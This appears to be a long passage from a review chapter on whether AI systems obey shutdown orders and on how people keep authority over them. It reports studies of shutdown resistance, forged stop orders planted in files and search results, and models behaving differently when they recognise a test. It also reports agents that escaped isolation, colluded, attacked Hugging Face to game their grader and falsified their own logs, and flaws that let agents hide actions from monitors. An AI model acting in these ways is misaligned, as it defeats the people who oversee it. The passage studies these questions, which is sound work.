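Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, but he thinks this is far from showing that future systems will resist when their actions would cause a catastrophe. Palisade studied a single task in which nothing serious was at stake, and most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from Grok 4. He suggests that the results for the other twelve models might even be evidence against widespread resistance.

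### Genuine orders and forged ones

Corrigibility requires a system to obey authorised people, so a good test must let the system find out who is giving the order. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) built such a test from recordings of AI agents at work. They cut each recording short, inserted an order to stop, and asked a model what it would do next. The model could check a digital signature to learn whether the order came from its authorised operator.

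The recordings came from two sets of programming tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between software developers and AI assistants. Seven models were each tested on 50 recordings from each source, with six wordings of the order and ten positions for it, making 63,000 tests. The models failed to stop in 0.8 per cent of the tests on SWE-bench Verified, 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat and 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.

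Biyani and colleagues also tested each model without the signature check, 300 times on each of the two sets of programming tasks. In a final test, they planted false stop orders in files and search results that the model read while working. The model should ignore these orders and keep working. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Obeyed a planted order |
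|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

A model that stops whenever anyone tells it to is not safe either. If the computer that runs a country's grid behaved like Gemini, an intruder could black out the country by hiding an instruction in a maintenance report. If it behaved like Qwen, it would ignore the intruder but would also often ignore genuine orders from the minister. Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored almost every planted order, but it also ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine ones until it could check the signature. Much of the apparent disobedience in these tests is therefore uncertainty about who gave the order.

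On SWE-chat, 61 per cent of the failures came after the signature check had confirmed that the order was genuine, so doubt doesn't explain all of them. Kimi, for example, verified one order and then asked for a delay because it had finished a repair but not yet submitted it. It took another order's warning that the computing budget was nearly spent as a reason to hurry. When there was no signature check, 77 per cent of failures were silent, meaning that the model kept working without refusing or asking for more time, so an operator who watched only for refusals would miss most failures.

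These rates are low, but operators increasingly run many agents at once. If each of 100 agents independently has a 1 per cent chance of ignoring an order to stop, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will ignore it.

### Stopping without obeying everything

In *The Pushback Paradox*, Bühler, Exler and colleagues (2026) ask whether a model can accept an order to stop without being a pushover. They use two games of up to 15 rounds, played for imaginary marshmallows. In the first, the model can take one marshmallow at any time or get two by waiting until the end, and the user orders it to take one now. In the second, it can start collecting one marshmallow per round or get three by waiting until the end, and the user orders it to wait. In both games, obeying the user leaves the model with fewer marshmallows.

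Twelve models played each game 20 times. Seven mostly obeyed both the order to take and the order to wait. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5-mini defied both in nearly every trial, and Claude Opus 4.6 often described the order to wait as a test or as manipulation. One small model obeyed the order to take but was mistaken about when the second game ended. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 refused the bad order to take but accepted the order to wait.

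Bühler and colleagues treat this last pattern as the best of both worlds. But it means waiting in all 40 trials, and a program that always printed "wait" would get the same score. A third game, in which taking paid more and the user gave no order, would help show whether the two Claude models were using judgement or just defaulting to inaction. Doing nothing can also be disastrous in a system that runs a food supply.

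The clearest result is that a model's behaviour can change from one version to the next. Opus 4.6 obeyed the order to wait in one trial out of 20, and its successor obeyed in all 20. A developer can apparently make large changes to this disposition in either direction.

### What models prefer

Shutdown tests cover only situations that somebody thought of. If models had stable preferences, researchers could use those preferences to predict behaviour in other situations. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such preferences by asking 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred. The pairs came from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property.

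To turn the answers into a ranking, they gave each outcome x an average value μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model prefers x to y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If x is worth 1 more than y on average and both variances are 1, the model should choose x about 76 per cent of the time.

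Larger models' preferences fitted such rankings better. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen triples of outcomes were circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Some of the rankings were disturbing. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American ones, and that its own well-being mattered more than that of a middle-class American. But larger models generally gave low rankings to outcomes in which an AI system gained power by coercion.

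Mazeika and colleagues also tested how models rate changes to their own preferences. They took two outcomes that a model ranked differently, described a future in which it ranked them the other way round, and had it rate that future against others. If a model strongly prefers peace to war and mildly prefers tea to coffee, a future in which it prefers war is a severe reversal and one in which it prefers coffee is a mild one. Larger models tended to rate severe reversals lower.

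Gallow's analysis would predict a trend in this direction, since he found that agents with random desires lean towards keeping the desires they have. But larger models may look more opposed to change partly because they answer more consistently, since a small model whose answers are close to random can't show any strong pattern. Mazeika and colleagues say that the results do not show today's models actively resisting changes to their values.

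Later work casts doubt on whether these rankings motivate models to do anything. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first confirmed that seven newer models had coherent rankings, which predicted 94 per cent of the choices that the researchers had held back. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations. In each prompt, they told the model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked high in some cases and low in others.

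The models did not produce detectably better work for the prize they preferred, as would be expected if the prize motivated them. Judges who did not know about the prizes chose that work 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, because work written after a plain appeal to try hard won 76.8 per cent of comparisons.

Models did worse work, however, when the prize was something harmful, of the kind most developers train them to refuse. That work won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons against work done for no stated prize. Some values therefore do affect what models produce, but these may be the values developers trained in deliberately, not the odd preferences that appear across many paired choices. Zhou and Ackerman did not test preferences about being changed, so a model's dislike of retraining might still affect its behaviour.

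Asking a model about its principles is no substitute for observing its choices. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares the principle a model says it follows with the one that best explains its choices in detailed scenarios. The paper examined three models but had to exclude Claude from this comparison because Claude's neutral answers stated no consistent preference.

### Helping people choose for themselves

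A model with no strong goals of its own could still end up directing people's lives if they kept asking it to decide for them. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) measured whether AI assistants encourage such reliance. One model wrote 500 messages from imaginary users for each of six situations, 25 assistants replied, and another model marked the replies. An assistant that always did what the researchers considered best for the user's independence would score 100 per cent.

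| What the imaginary user does | What the assistant should do | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for help but leaves out something essential | Ask about it | 24.2% |
| Wants to give up money for the sake of an eccentric value | Accept the value and help | 42.1% |
| Includes a false statement in a long message | Correct it | 39.6% |
| Asks the assistant to make an important life decision | Leave the decision to the user | 39.2% |
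| Asks for guidance on coursework without the answer | Guide without giving the answer | 33.5% |
| Proposes a close personal or professional relationship | Explain why it can't fill that role | 33.0% |

When a user faced a decision such as whether to leave a job, a typical assistant expressed some hesitation and then recommended what to do. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5 per cent on leaving such decisions to the user, and xAI's averaged 17.8 per cent. But Anthropic's models scored lowest on accepting eccentric values, at 25.1 per cent, and Meta's scored highest, at 56.2 per cent. An assistant that simply follows instructions will respect a user's strange taste for palindromes, but will also decide whether she should divorce if she asks it to.

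The newest models in the study asked for missing information far more often than earlier ones, but scores for keeping relationships within bounds fell from about 90 per cent for the Claude 3.5 models to between 12 and 24 per cent for the Claude 4 models.

People disagree about what supports a person's independence, and some would see nothing wrong with an AI companion. As a check on the model's marks, 468 people marked 900 of the replies. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the model's marks agreed with the average human mark at 0.58, while individual people agreed with the average of the others at only 0.32. The model's marks are therefore at least as consistent as human ones. But each test is a single message, which can't reveal the habits, formed over months, through which people probably hand over decisions. Sturgeon and colleagues also warn developers not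 to treat the scores as a target.

Another approach is to train an assistant to protect the user's choices. Russell's assistance games require a machine to work out what a person wants, and language models are not yet reliable at this. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* that when models estimate how much a person would pay for things, no single set of values fits all the estimates. If a model estimates that someone would pay £30 for a lamp and £50 for a chair, it should also estimate that they would pay £20 to swap the lamp for the chair, but the answers often don't add up.

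*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that helps people write code without trying to infer what the finished program is for. Instead, it aims to increase the person's empowerment, which roughly means how much her next actions affect what happens later. The assistant should write routine lines, because her typing them would decide very little, and stop to let her choose when the program could go several ways.

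A language model estimates the probability of each continuation of the text, and the assistant learns to write the longest one whose probability stays above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the next four words have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. The first three words together have a probability of 0.73, and adding the fourth lowers it to 0.22, so the assistant stops after three words.

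In a test with 18 people, 78 per cent preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. The preferred assistant made 38 per cent fewer suggestions, and participants accepted its suggestions 31 per cent more often. In simulations where a language model acted as the programmer, it nearly tripled the rate of correct solutions compared with an assistant that had only learned to imitate human code.

This is good evidence that an assistant can be more useful by doing less. But predictable choices can still be important. If a dispatcher always supplies the hospital first, an assistant that took over the decision because it was predictable would leave her no occasion to change her mind. A city's vote might be easy to forecast too. Ellis and colleagues used predictability as a stand-in for what matters to people, which works well for code but would need much more justification in government.

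### Dividing resources among people

In the tests described so far, the model controlled nothing that people needed. Researchers at Google DeepMind have run experiments in which an AI system did control something people needed, though only in games for small amounts of money. Each system was a neural network that the researchers trained for one game.

In the earliest of these experiments, reported in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), players started with unequal wealth and invested in a common fund, and the system learned to share out the proceeds in a way that would win as many of the players' votes as possible. Its scheme made up for some of the initial inequality and penalised people who contributed little. A majority preferred it to the schemes that human players had designed.

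Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024), in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, studied a game in which four players draw on a common pool that can run out. In each round a planner gives them shares, and each player decides how much to keep and how much to return. Returned money grows, but if players keep too much, the pool empties and the game ends. This time the researchers set the planner's objective themselves, which was to maximise the players' total earnings.

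They compared the AI planner with simple rules. With R in the pool, a player who returned c in the last round gets

w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × c / (total returned)

Players get equal shares when w is 1 and shares proportional to what they returned when w is 0. Suppose the pool holds 180 after three players returned equal amounts and the fourth returned nothing. With equal shares, everyone gets 45, so the fourth player does best by never returning anything. With proportional shares, the first three get 60 each and the fourth gets nothing, which leaves her with nothing to return and so no share in any later round.

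In the first experiment, 640 people played in groups of four for up to 40 rounds. Only 5 per cent of the groups with equal shares kept the pool going to the end. With proportional shares 60 per cent did, but never with all four players still taking part. With the AI planner 65 per cent did, and in more than half of these groups all four players were still taking part. People earned about 150 per cent more in total under the planner than under proportional shares. Their earnings were also more equal, with a Gini coefficient (0 if everyone has the same, 1 if one person has everything) of just over 0.2 instead of just under 0.4.

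The planner had learned to cut off people who kept too much, but only briefly, and to vary its generosity with the size of the pool. Koster and colleagues then wrote a simple rule that imitated it. The rule worked about as well and players liked it better, perhaps because they could understand it. In this game, at least, people could use what the planner had discovered without needing the planner itself. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) studies the same question in networks, where each participant is also a small pool for its neighbours.

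The planner gave up nothing by giving money to the players, because it had no other use for the money. In the inequality n + w > c, its cost c was zero, and its designers had supplied the concern for people. The experiment shows that a machine can manage a shared resource well if somebody gives it that aim, but not that a machine with its own use for the resource would share it. The planner trained on simulated players that closely copied human behaviour. A system aiming to take as much as possible for itself could use the same simulations to find the highest tax that people would keep paying, as Thompson's autocrat would like to do.

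Language models have also run small businesses. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, with instructions to make a profit. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work. It lost money, partly because staff talked it into giving discounts. Customers got much of what they wanted simply by asking, which is the weakness that Bühler's first game is designed to test. Newer models are much more capable, so the experiment is better evidence of how easily people could steer a model in 2025 than of how well a model can run a shop now.

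### Models that recognise a test

All of these situations were staged, and a model may behave differently when it suspects this. In Anthropic's tests with the fictional company, Claude Opus 4 took harmful action in 55 per cent of runs where it wrote that it thought the situation was real, and in less than 7 per cent of runs where it wrote that it was being tested.

To find out how obvious their tests were, Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from a test. The average was about 0.95 or higher for the two sets of programming tasks. It was 0.79 for the sessions with real developers, close to the 0.81 for transcripts of genuine use. Recordings of real work are therefore harder to recognise as tests, but the models being tested might detect clues that these two judges missed.

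The problem gets worse as models become more capable. Suppose we think a system is equally likely to be one that sincerely accepts shutdown or one that resists whenever it believes the situation is real. If the second kind recognises one test in ten, seeing a system pass raises our confidence that it is sincere from 50 to 91 per cent. If the second kind recognises 95 tests in 100, a pass raises our confidence only to 51 per cent. Running more tests doesn't help much if the system can recognise them all by the same clue.

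Biyani and colleagues test only what an agent does after it is ordered to shut down. They point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never giving the order would get a perfect score. The test also would not reveal the fault in the computer that shows the minister only reassuring reports.

The results so far show no steady trend to extend to a superintelligence. Palisade found the most resistance in the most capable models of 2025, at least before the researchers clarified their instructions. In 2026, GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 were among the most obedient when they could check the order, while Qwen 3.8 27B, a much smaller model, was the least obedient on average. What developers train a model to do seems to matter at least as much as how capable it is.

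The model also had little at stake, since avoiding shutdown only gave it a few more maths problems to solve. Tarsney's theorems predict that the temptation to seize power becomes strong when an agent has a real chance of getting nearly everything it wants. No laboratory can safely give a model that chance, and a simulated one would test only the models that believed it was real.

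## What systems already at work show

People already use AI for their own purposes, so researchers can study, without staging experiments, whether people direct the AI or the AI directs them. These systems are far less capable than a superintelligence, but people do let them make decisions.

A dispatcher at the ministry delegates a task when she tells the computer to balance tonight's electrical load. She uses it for advice when she asks which district should lose power and then decides for herself. She takes orders from it when it assigns her the night shift and docks her pay for arriving late. She sets the goal in the first two cases, but the orders serve her employer's goals.

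### Advice in ordinary conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined a random sample of 1.5 million conversations with Claude on Anthropic's consumer website between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that could give the user false beliefs, replace her moral judgement with the model's, or let the model decide what she does in matters that depend on her values. For example, a model might agree that the government is following her, declare her partner abusive, or write the message that ends the relationship.

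To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations instead of people. Claude Haiku 4.5 discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each measure. For actions, a case is mild if the user asks "should I send this now?" but still makes the decision herself, moderate if she regularly hands over significant decisions to the AI, and severe if she hands over many such decisions in several areas of her life.

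On a set of conversations that people also rated, more than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of the human ratings. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a model that rated every conversation "mild" would miss by more than one level only on the severe ones.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, though each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate cases seem to be much more common. When Sharma and colleagues looked more closely at users who had handed over their actions to a moderate or severe degree, they had 13,172 conversations to work with, equal to nearly 0.9 per cent of the sample.

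The rates also varied widely by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate problem of some kind, as did about 5 per cent of those about health or society. The figure was below 1 per cent for software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all conversations. The overall rate is therefore low partly because so many people use Claude to write code.

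Some users asked the model what to say to a romantic interest, sent its words unchanged, and came back for the next message, sometimes more than a hundred times. Others called the model "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. It is hard to say who is directing whom in such a conversation, since the user gave the model that role and can end the conversation. When the researchers searched for users who submitted to the model, they also found many who had made the model call *them* master.

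Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in a different sample, made up of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe problems rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before the sharp rise, but the rise took several months, so it does not look like the effect of a single release.

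Changes in who leaves feedback could also produce such a trend. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 rated conversations show the problem and 500 are complaints about the model's mistakes. If a better model halves the complaints and nothing else changes, the share of conversations showing the problem rises from 1 to 1.3 per cent, even though people rely on the model no more than before.

Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe problems more often than to the average conversation. They also gave high ratings when they had adopted a false belief, presumably because they did not know it was false. Ratings were well below average only when users had acted on the model's advice or judgement and showed signs, such as regret, that doing so went against their own values. Training a model directly on such ratings could therefore reward it for misleading users who don't notice.

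Companies usually train language models using scores from a second model, which predicts which answers people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's scoring models on 360 prompts they had designed to tempt a model into taking over. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each prompt. Choosing the highest-scoring answers did not much change the rate of taking over. This suggests that the standard method does not push models strongly towards running people's lives, but does little to stop them either.

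The study is weakest on harm because a transcript seldom shows what the user values or what she did next. It mostly measures whether a conversation *could* lead someone astray. In 0.048 per cent of conversations it found signs that a user had adopted a false belief, and in 0.018 per cent it found signs that she had acted against her own values. Some people had sent a message the model wrote and then complained that "it wasn't me". Both figures are probably underestimates, since someone who regrets taking a chatbot's advice may never go back to tell it. But a user who replies "perfect, I'll send this" may have got what she wanted. To tell whether the model left her worse off, we would need to know what she would have written alone or with a friend's help.

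The sample also covers only one company's users, and Anthropic employs some of the researchers and made the models used for the rating. More fundamentally, the study does not count losing a skill as disempowerment if people can still act on their values without it. By this definition, someone who has forgotten how to navigate by the stars but owns a satellite navigator is not disempowered. Similarly, the ministry lost little when its engineers retired, as long as the computer kept doing what officials wanted. The low rates are therefore not evidence against the gradual dependence that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

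### Software that gives orders

Many people take orders from software without having asked to. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about 15 kinds of tool that instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, from programs that set schedules to ones that penalise poor performance. The table gives the percentage of managers whose firms had at least one tool of each type.

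| Type of tool | United States | France, Germany, Italy and Spain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 90% | 79% | 40% |
| Instructs workers | about 90% | 69% | 25% |
| Monitors workers | about 90% | 67% | 32% |
| Evaluates workers | about 90% | 35% | 11% |

These figures cover any software that even partly automates a manager's task, including a simple program that fills in a rota, so they do not mean that an AI system manages nine in ten American workers. Firms also use the tools less when more is at stake for the worker. Across all six countries, 23 per cent of managers said their firms used software to reward good work, and 14 per cent said their firms used it to punish poor work.

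The employer sets the software's goals. A program that gives a nurse six night shifts in a row is minimising a cost that the hospital chose, and the hospital can change the program or switch it off. But software can make an order harder to contest. A ward sister can listen to a nurse whose child is ill, while the program may have nowhere to enter that fact. If the manager can't follow the software's reasoning either, the nurse has nobody to argue with. Among managers who used the tools, 27 per cent said they could not follow the reasoning, and 28 per cent said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision.

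Even so, 60 per cent of managers thought the tools improved their decisions, partly by giving managers more autonomy. This fits the view that such software mainly strengthens the people who control it. In a country where 90 per cent of firms use these tools, a worker who changes jobs will probably still take orders from software on behalf of her new employer.

Managers may not be the best source on how algorithmic management affects workers. The OECD reports that nearly 90 per cent of them said their firm had at least one safeguard, most often a set of guidelines, and it calls for more research on whether the safeguards work. In *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), the Trade Union Advisory Committee, which represents unions at the OECD, treats the same survey as evidence that protections are inadequate. Two European Union agencies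 surveyed workers themselves, and CEC European Managers' *Supervisors or System Stewards?* (2026) summarises the results. Three-quarters of participants reported constant time tracking, and two-thirds reported monitoring of their communications and screens, though these figures do not necessarily apply to European workers in general.

### Agents that hire people

Since February 2026, AI agents have also been able to hire people directly. On RentAHuman, a website that two software engineers launched that month, people list their skills and hourly rates. An AI agent can then hire them for jobs it can't do itself, such as making deliveries, taking photographs or attending an event, and they receive payment in cryptocurrency. According to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'*, 130 people had applied by the day after the launch.

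By the summer the company claimed more than 776,000 sign-ups, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). There is much less evidence of paid work. Early on, the site claimed more than 70,000 people and only about 70 agents, but Landes's *Rent-a-Human* reported that researchers could find just 83 visible profiles. A $40 job collecting a parcel from a post office had attracted 30 applicants and was still not done. A reporter who looked for work on the site for two days in February earned nothing, according to the title of Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026).

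The agent does not usually choose the goal here either. As JURIST notes, it normally acts for a company or a developer, which makes it something like a foreman. The person can turn the job down and sets her own rate. But if the early numbers were right, there were a thousand registered people for every agent, so anyone who held out for better pay would have been easy to replace.

The commentary in JURIST also cites the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen, who warned forty years ago that a company might one day lose all its human members without anybody noticing, because its products and paperwork would look the same. A company like that could hire workers through RentAHuman who could not know whether any person wanted the job done. The site does not yet provide an example of such a company.

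Stock expects people to compete for the chance to serve a superintelligence, and the number of sign-ups gives this some support. It is weaker evidence about whether a system would go on needing people. According to the start-up investor Y Combinator, RentAHuman's current uses include a laundromat managed by an AI and collecting data for AI and robotics companies. RentAHuman's founders expect AI to create more work for people, but some of the data people are now paid to collect may help build robots that can do the collecting.

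### Research that models lead

AI companies delegate the work of building better models to the models they already have. In a September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed regularly publishing figures on how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents, and how much computing power goes to each use.

Anthropic rates AI's role in its research on a scale from the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where it works with no human involvement. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it does most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up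 from less than 1 per cent in February, and that more than 90 per cent was at level 3 or above. None of the measured work was at level 5.

"Leads" is a slightly misleading word for level 4. People at Anthropic delegate more to Claude than they would if they specified every step, but they still give it its tasks and can reject the results.

Anthropic compiled these figures itself from internal messages and other work records. The company benefits if customers think Claude very capable and if regulators think it well supervised, so the direction of any bias is unclear. The share of work a model leads also does not measure how important that work is, since a model could lead a quarter of the tasks and have little influence on the main decisions, or lead a few tasks that matter a great deal.

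METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the section on automated research in an earlier risk report, which Anthropic published in February. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model, and METR criticised its sample size and the framing of its questions. METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before it could do all of it. The September index doesn't rest on that survey, and Anthropic says it will let independent evaluators work inside the company and check such figures.

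In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time. An automated monitor screened each action before the agent carried it out. Of more than a billion decisions that month, it blocked over 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system, which examines work afterwards, flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person.

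If one flagged transcript in 500 described something a person ought to know about, there would be 200 such transcripts a week, and people would see only a quarter of them even if the automated review always picked serious cases. The company's staff have little time to read more. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude now produces code so fast that human review has become the limit on how quickly Anthropic can work. A company in that position has a reason to delegate the checking to models too. If it does, its staff will learn about one set of models mainly from the reports of another.

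### Agents that exceeded their authority

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and began to cooperate. About 700 took part in the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

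Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, so they looked for ways to get a passing score by deceiving the program that marked their work. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. Agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents also made small falsifications to the record of their own actions.

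The agents treated another company's computers as a means to a narrow goal, much as we would expect from Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments. But their behavior did not fully match that of the self-protecting machines in those arguments. Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the group, and one coordinated much of the work by handing out hundreds of assignments. A safety plan based on the assumption that each agent will act alone would not have covered this cooperation. The incident is weaker evidence about what such agents do in ordinary jobs, because OpenAI had assigned them hacking tasks and some ran on an internal model that it describes as highly persistent.

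The investigation had limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential material from the report. They had far too much to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that a wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its decisions about how to write the report, but it stands by its conclusions.

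Much less capable models have overstepped too. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had asked it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026). The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. In another case, a model should have stopped before submitting forms to a government website but submitted them.

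Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) adds that the model's instructions barred it from creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but did not explicitly forbid submitting forms. A clearer instruction might have prevented the behaviour, as in the shutdown tests that Google DeepMind's researchers reran. The same cannot be said of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they knew they were exceeding their task.

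Anthropic describes most of the incidents it disclosed in October as persistence, meaning that Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. Customers often pay for an assistant that works around obstacles, since one that gave up at the first error message would be of little use. Developers who train an assistant to keep trying also have to teach it which obstacles someone chose to put there.

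People often learned what AI systems had done only weeks or months later. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the tip in October, more than eleven weeks after the model had sent it. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports on a list of 59 public incidents from July 2025 to September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators had not intended. The median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days, and fewer than a quarter of the disclosures fully explained the cause. Manifold Security, which compiled the list, sells protection against such incidents, and the list can't show how many incidents never became public. OpenAI alone has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents since it began reviewing their behaviour after the July attack.

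### Decisions to stop

People have nevertheless stopped these systems when they decided to. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, one stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives two reasons: the Hugging Face attack, and early evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. The company said its stricter security had caused significant costs and delays.

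OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October. Anthropic ended the testing process that had produced the false murder tip and said it was changing how it trains its models.

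These accounts show no sign that a model resisted a pause or talked anyone out of one, and the company gave up time and money to carry out the pause. In terms of the minister's example, the switch works and officials are still willing to use it. But they can use it only if they know there is something to stop. In October METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, disclosed a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every such flaw affecting its production safeguards, though the two organisations had not verified this.

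OpenAI also relied on AI to decide when it was safe to resume training. It had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found flaws that people had missed. Help Net Security reports that the company expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. Using AI this way is a practical version of Good's hope that the machine will tell people how to keep it under control, but it works only as long as the agents report what they find.

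Competition could make the next pause harder. Anthropic has argued that if one laboratory stops alone, the main effect is to change who leads. It has called for a system that would let laboratories in several countries slow down together and check that the others have too.

The pauses were also easier than the one the minister faces in the tenth year. OpenAI stopped training and internal research, which cost it money and delayed its future models, but it did not have to withdraw a system that kept a city's lights on.

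## The dispute over handing authority to AI

Some people who work on AI risk think that humanity should one day deliberately put an AI system in charge, once it is satisfied that the system is aligned. Critics call support for such a handover "handoverism".

In *Types of Handoff to AIs*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, distinguishes handing over decisions from handing over trust. A programmer hands over decisions when she stops choosing how to organise her files and accepts whatever an AI model suggests unless it is obviously absurd. Trust concerns how much harm the system could do if it turned on people. If engineers connect an AI system to every circuit breaker in a country but a dispatcher still approves each power cut, the country has handed over trust but not decisions.

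### Five versions of the proposal

The blogger Scott Alexander defends handing authority to AI in *Against Against Handover* (2026). Parekh's *AI: 'Handoverism'* (2026) lists five versions of the idea: "Kemalist AI", "President Claude", "Parliament of Angels", "Night Watchman" and "God".

Most of these names come from familiar institutions. Turkey's army long saw itself as the guardian of the secular republic that Kemal Atatürk founded, and it removed several elected governments. A Kemalist computer would presumably leave ministers alone until one of them cancelled an election. A night-watchman state only protects people from violence and theft, so a night-watchman computer might stop sabotage of the grid but let parliament decide who got electricity in a shortage. A computer acting as president or parliament would govern from day to day, and one acting as a god would have no limits on its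 authority.

The modest versions need more power than they seem to. A computer could remove a minister backed by the army only if it could defeat the army, and a computer that powerful could also govern. People under a Kemalist AI would be relying on its restraint, so Sparrow's argument about domination applies to them almost as much as to people under a godlike AI.

In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports that Alexander seems to favour "God". If people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity. He suggests telling it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". The off-switch game partly supports him, because orders from people who understand much less than the machine mostly add mistakes. But his position depends almost entirely on people being able to establish that the AI is aligned.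 Teslo asks how they could ever establish that such a system was benevolent. A deceptive system that recognised their tests would also pass them.

### The last stage of Plan A

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four co-authors expect that, without intervention, AI would take over AI research completely in about 2030 and soon produce a superintelligence. Under the plan they recommend, Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to delay this until 2040. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and each country knows that the other could destroy its computing centres. They don't predict that governments will adopt the plan, but they try to predict what would happen if governments did.

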